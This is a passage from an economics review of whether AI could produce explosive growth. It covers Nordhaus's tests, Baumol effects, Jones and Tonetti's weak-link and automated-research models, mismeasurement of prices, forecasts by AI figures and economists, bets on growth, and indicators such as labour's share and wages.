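| Rising capital share of income | Weakly positive: explosion around 2100 | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | No update |
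| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Weakly positive: more than 100 years away | Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000 |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology | Negative | No broad acceleration by 2025 |

The model depends most on the elasticity, which is hard to estimate. Nordhaus's own estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12, depending partly on whether he allows technology to favour one input over time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite newer studies that put the elasticity well below one, including a review of many estimates that arrives at an average of 0.3. These studies make an explosion look less likely than it did in 2017, but they describe earlier machines, and AI may be a closer substitute for labour.

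In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He extended the trend since 2000 and estimated that the United States would reach that level around 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, the share rises slightly more slowly and would reach 80 percent around 2120. Both dates assume that the share rises in a straight line, which is a poor way to predict explosive growth. Economists also disagree about why capital's share has risen, and part of the rise may come from housing or from errors in measuring income.

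The two tests that measure capital directly show little sign of acceleration. The total capital stock has fallen relative to output since 1960. Computers grew 21 percent a year faster than output in the 1990s, but only 6 percent faster between 2000 and 2012. Information equipment, software, research and other intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 9.1 percent in 1990, and then only to 10.1 percent in 2012.

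If statisticians underestimate improvements in computers, TFP growth should look unusually fast in the industries that use them. An airline that plans its routes with better software, for example, carries more passengers with the same measured inputs. Nordhaus's last test looked for this effect by comparing 1987–2000 with 2000–14, concentrating on industries whose output is fairly easy to measure. TFP growth slowed in 20 of the 34 industries and groups he lists. Li's industry figures for 2024–25 suggest that AI has not yet changed this pattern.

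### Spending shifts to what improves slowly

The economist William Baumol described the force that works against explosive growth. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes today as it did in 1800, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, they spend a growing share of their income on something whose productivity hardly improves.

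Total growth is an average weighted by spending, so this shift lowers it. If one sector improves 10 percentage points a year faster than another and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 0.5, the ratio of spending on the faster sector to spending on the slower one falls by about 5 percent a year and halves in about 14 years.

Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. After 1990 such categories tended to gain a little share instead, though the relationship was too weak to be reliable. Even strongly rising shares would not by themselves produce explosive growth, because overall growth would level off at the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

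Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to production. They divide it into tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, and assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Every task is then essential, and the slowest-improving ones act as "weak links" that hold back the total. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a given share of GDP. If the output of all other tasks stayed the same, total output would be multiplied by

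(1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table shows the percentage gain in GDP.

| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All thinking work done by people | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

A gain of 19 percent from infinitely productive machines seems very small. One reason is that the formula leaves out what happens to the people the machines replace. If thinking work employs half of all labour, and everyone who did it moves to the remaining tasks and works as productively as the people already there, the same model gives a gain of 48 percent.

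A gain of 48 percent spread over ten years would add 4 percentage points to annual growth, and the same gain over three years would add 14 points. Weak links limit how much richer a given wave of automation can make an economy, but they don't prevent a short burst of very fast growth if the wave comes quickly.

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth, estimating that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 points a year faster than people's since 1950 and that most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. This estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about when firms automated each task, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap in productivity growth between machines and people falls from 3.6 points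 a year to 0.1.

### Automated research

Growth could also become explosive if machines did research. In Kremer's account of world history, larger populations produced more ideas, and those ideas supported still larger populations, until richer families began having fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restore this loop, because a richer economy can build more computers to do research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted.

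The loop grows only if each round is larger than the last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research gets harder as ideas accumulate. The research productivity estimates of Bloom and his co-authors imply that a 3 percent increase in research spending eventually adds only 1 percent to the stock of ideas. So without population growth, economic growth can explode only if a 1 percent increase in ideas raises output, and with it research spending, by more than 3 percent.

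In the first of their two versions, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950. An extra 1 percent of ideas then raises output by about 2.8 percent, which leads to another 0.94 percent of ideas, and each later round is smaller. Growth in output per person rises, but only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. An extra 1 percent of ideas raises output by about 6 percent, which pays for another 2 percent of ideas. Growth reaches about 6 percent a year in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate, so the actual economy is already behind the projected path.

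The weak-link argument also applies to research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that a few tasks that are hard to automate can prevent explosive growth even when machines do nearly all the work of producing ideas. Even if AI can design a drug in an afternoon, for example, people still have to run the clinical trial. In the paper's framework, explosive growth becomes possible once AI fully automates both research and production.

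In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent before 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. The effect is small because experiments still depend on physical work and ideas take time to accumulate. They think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors built a model that includes more of this feedback, and it produced explosive growth.

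### What mismeasurement does to these arguments

A steady understatement of growth lends little support to any of them. Nordhaus's productivity test would still fail, because correcting for it would leave the slowdown unchanged. If the understatement were one percentage point a year, the leap to explosive growth would be slightly smaller, from about 3 percent a year to 20 instead of from 2 to 20.

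If the statistics understated output growth by one percentage point every year, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would not change, because the extra point enters their equations as productivity growth from other sources. But TFP growth since 1950 would be 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.2, and the share of it that depended on new automation would fall from at least 87 percent to about 47 percent. That would weaken the case for expecting more automation to transform future growth.

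Biased prices can also distort the elasticity. Bontadini and colleagues derive it from

change in (capital's income ÷ labour's income) = (σ − 1) × change in (wage ÷ rental price of capital),

with both changes in percent. Suppose that capital's income rises by 1 percent a year relative to labour's, while the statistics show its rental price falling by 5 percent a year relative to wages. The implied elasticity is 1.2. If the true fall is 10 percent, the elasticity is 1.1. Missing part of a price fall therefore makes the elasticity look further from one than it is, but doesn't move it from one side to the other. Only an error in the income shares, or a price that really moved in the opposite direction, could do that.

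Income shares also contain errors. Statisticians have to estimate what a company earns from the computers it owns, because nobody observes it. They assume the earnings cover a return to the owner, wear, and the loss in value as prices fall. Suppose the return is 6 percent a year and wear is 20 percent. Official statistics show computer prices falling 19 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 7 percent in 2004–14, which implies that $100 of computers earned $45 a year in the first period and $33 in the second. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf estimated corrected falls of 27 and 19 percent, which raise those figures to $53 and $45.

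The price errors affect one of the best pieces of evidence for weak links. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If we adjust both figures for these errors, the share falls from about 5.1 percent to 4.1 percent, a decline of about a fifth instead of nearly a third.

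Dunn, Hall and Dauda found that quality-adjusted medical prices fell relative to inflation between 2000 and 2017. Official medical prices, by contrast, have risen faster than general inflation, and health care has taken a growing share of spending, as Baumol's argument predicts for a slowly improving service. If the adjusted prices are right, people spent more on health care as it got cheaper, as they would if demand were elastic. Ageing and rising incomes also increased health spending, so this doesn't prove that demand is elastic. It does mean that a large part of the apparent drag on growth from slow sectors could be a measurement error.

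### Does AI replace labour where earlier machines assisted it?

Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement was too small to explain the slowdown after 2004, but they don't think this settles what will happen with AI. Better chips and free online services still needed people to use them, so human time and attention limited what they could add to the economy. AI could replace those people, in which case the failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth would be weak evidence about the future.

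Nordhaus illustrates the difference with pilots. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

But earlier machines replaced people too. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Adding machines ended the demand for them around 1900, but there was other work for people to do. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines performed 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and productivity growth slowed over that time.

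The past record is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about complete automation, which nobody has observed. As long as some essential tasks still need people, wages and spending can shift towards those tasks, as they have before. AI's growing ability to do office work doesn't by itself show that complete automation is near, because many of the remaining tasks involve physical work, personal responsibility or company that people want from other people.

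New tasks in which people have the advantage could also keep appearing. Nordhaus cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe a race between automating old tasks and inventing these new ones. He adds that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than anyone creates them.

### The current forecasts

People who work in AI often forecast growth far above anything a rich country has sustained. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for years in the 2030s when the economy doubles.

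| Source | Growth, % a year | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | 100 | Some years in the 2030s |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 or more | Within a decade |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15 | 2030 |
| Amodei | 10–15 | No date given |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry version | 10 | 2040 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5 | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past-trend version | 2.5 | 2075 |

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues and the two versions from Jones and Tonetti show what follows from particular assumptions. They are not predictions.

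The economists Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very fast, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a large change, since growth of 4.7 percent a year makes people twice as rich after 15 years. At 16.6 percent, they would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

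For double-digit growth, they think, five conditions must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce materials or other things it can't fully produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much economic value.
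5. AI automates research, and technology itself advances explosively.

The evidence bears most directly on the first two conditions. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Computers' falling share of income suggests that people don't automatically spend more on whatever improves fastest. The third condition currently looks more likely to hold, since companies are investing heavily in data centres. But if AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, demand for consumer goods could grow more slowly than the capacity to make them.

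The five conditions are probably not all necessary. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's thinking work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, though faster research contributes hardly anything. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the economy can make that gain only once from the same tasks. The fifth condition therefore matters more for sustaining such growth than for starting it.

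In the same paper's modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI, and in the middle scenario 8.3 percent higher. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. Putting the median answers into the model gave a result close to the middle scenario.

Requiring five conditions at once can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. The true chance would be higher because the conditions are linked. AI that could automate most office work within a few years could probably also automate much of research.

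Moll has bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side pays $240,000 if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Otherwise it wins $60,000. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others took the other side. At those odds, their side makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so they need not believe that it will happen.

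Other economists disagree widely even without considering explosive growth. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024 that use the same formula with different inputs. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 0.7. The formula multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cut costs by 15 percent in tasks worth 5 percent of GDP, TFP would rise by 0.75 percent in total. Because nobody can save more than the full cost of a task, the method can't predict explosive growth, so its results aren't evidence against it.

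In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. The slow electrification of factories fits this view, as does the gap they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

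Their argument is mainly about timing, and AI could weaken it. Bontadini and colleagues point out that coordinating other people's work is itself a task. Firms already hire consultants and buy software to do some of it, and AI may do more. New firms that organise their work around AI could also displace older ones that fail to change. In regulated work such as medicine, however, new firms face the same rules as old ones.

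Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting points than in their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of roughly 2 percent growth needs a great deal of evidence to expect 20 percent, more than someone who starts from ten thousand years of rising growth rates. Better price indices could narrow the disagreement only a little, because even a generous correction leaves growth since 1870 far below explosive rates.

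### Would GDP show an explosion?

Past errors in price indices were far too small to hide explosive growth. If true growth were 20 percent a year and the statistics understated it by one or two percentage points, official GDP growth would still be 18 or 19 percent. If explosive growth produced more houses, food, vehicles and medicine, it would be unmistakable.

Growth concentrated in AI services would be easier to miss. Suppose households spent 10 percent of their budgets on AI services whose quality-adjusted price fell by 90 percent a year, while the official index showed no change. Measured consumption growth would be about 9 percentage points a year too low. AI's present share of household spending is far smaller, and a 10 percent share could last only if people found valuable uses for roughly ten times as much AI each year as the year before.

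Korinek and McKelvey compare AI companies to a country that exports more and more at collapsing prices. Each new model competes mostly with slightly older models, so most of the gain in output doesn't show up in the value of sales. They think this could change once AI competes mainly with human workers. Its price would then depend partly on wages and might fall more slowly, and growth in AI capacity would add more directly to GDP. The change could appear abruptly in the statistics, but they would still miss gains in public services that statisticians value at cost.

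GDP can also be misleading, because it rises when companies build data centres, whether or not the AI inside them is useful. Furman notes that this extra demand came when the economy was already close to full employment, when the Federal Reserve tends to offset it with higher interest rates. In his simulation, if the building boom ended and the related stock market gains were lost, their effect on GDP would reverse faster than it had built up.

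Labour's share of income is one of several other figures that could help to identify an explosion early. It falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. Estimating it requires no quality adjustment, though a rise in monopoly power would also lower it. There is no agreed level at which it signals an explosion. Capital receives 55 percent of income in the Korinek scenario when growth reaches 15 percent, while growth of 20 percent in Nordhaus's model requires a capital share of 80 percent.

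Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of income and the rental price of AI services. A falling price shows that the technology is improving, and a rising share shows that firms are using it. Their price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms combine AI with other inputs are less encouraging, and are consistent with an economy that has weak links and invests too little in reorganising work. Cloud computing distorts the income share in individual industries, because a firm that rents AI records a purchase instead of income from capital.

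Energy use can be measured without price indices. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of an earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, under which a 30 percent jump in either world output or world energy consumption above its previous peak counts as explosive growth. But a measure based on energy can miss explosive growth that comes from greater efficiency. Nordhaus calculates that the electricity needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers.

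Wages may show most clearly what kind of change is under way. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, pay for office and professional work in 2030 is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. Such a gap would mean AI was replacing labour on a large scale and the remaining human tasks had become the bottleneck. If pay for the remaining tasks then began to fall as well, machines might be taking over those too.
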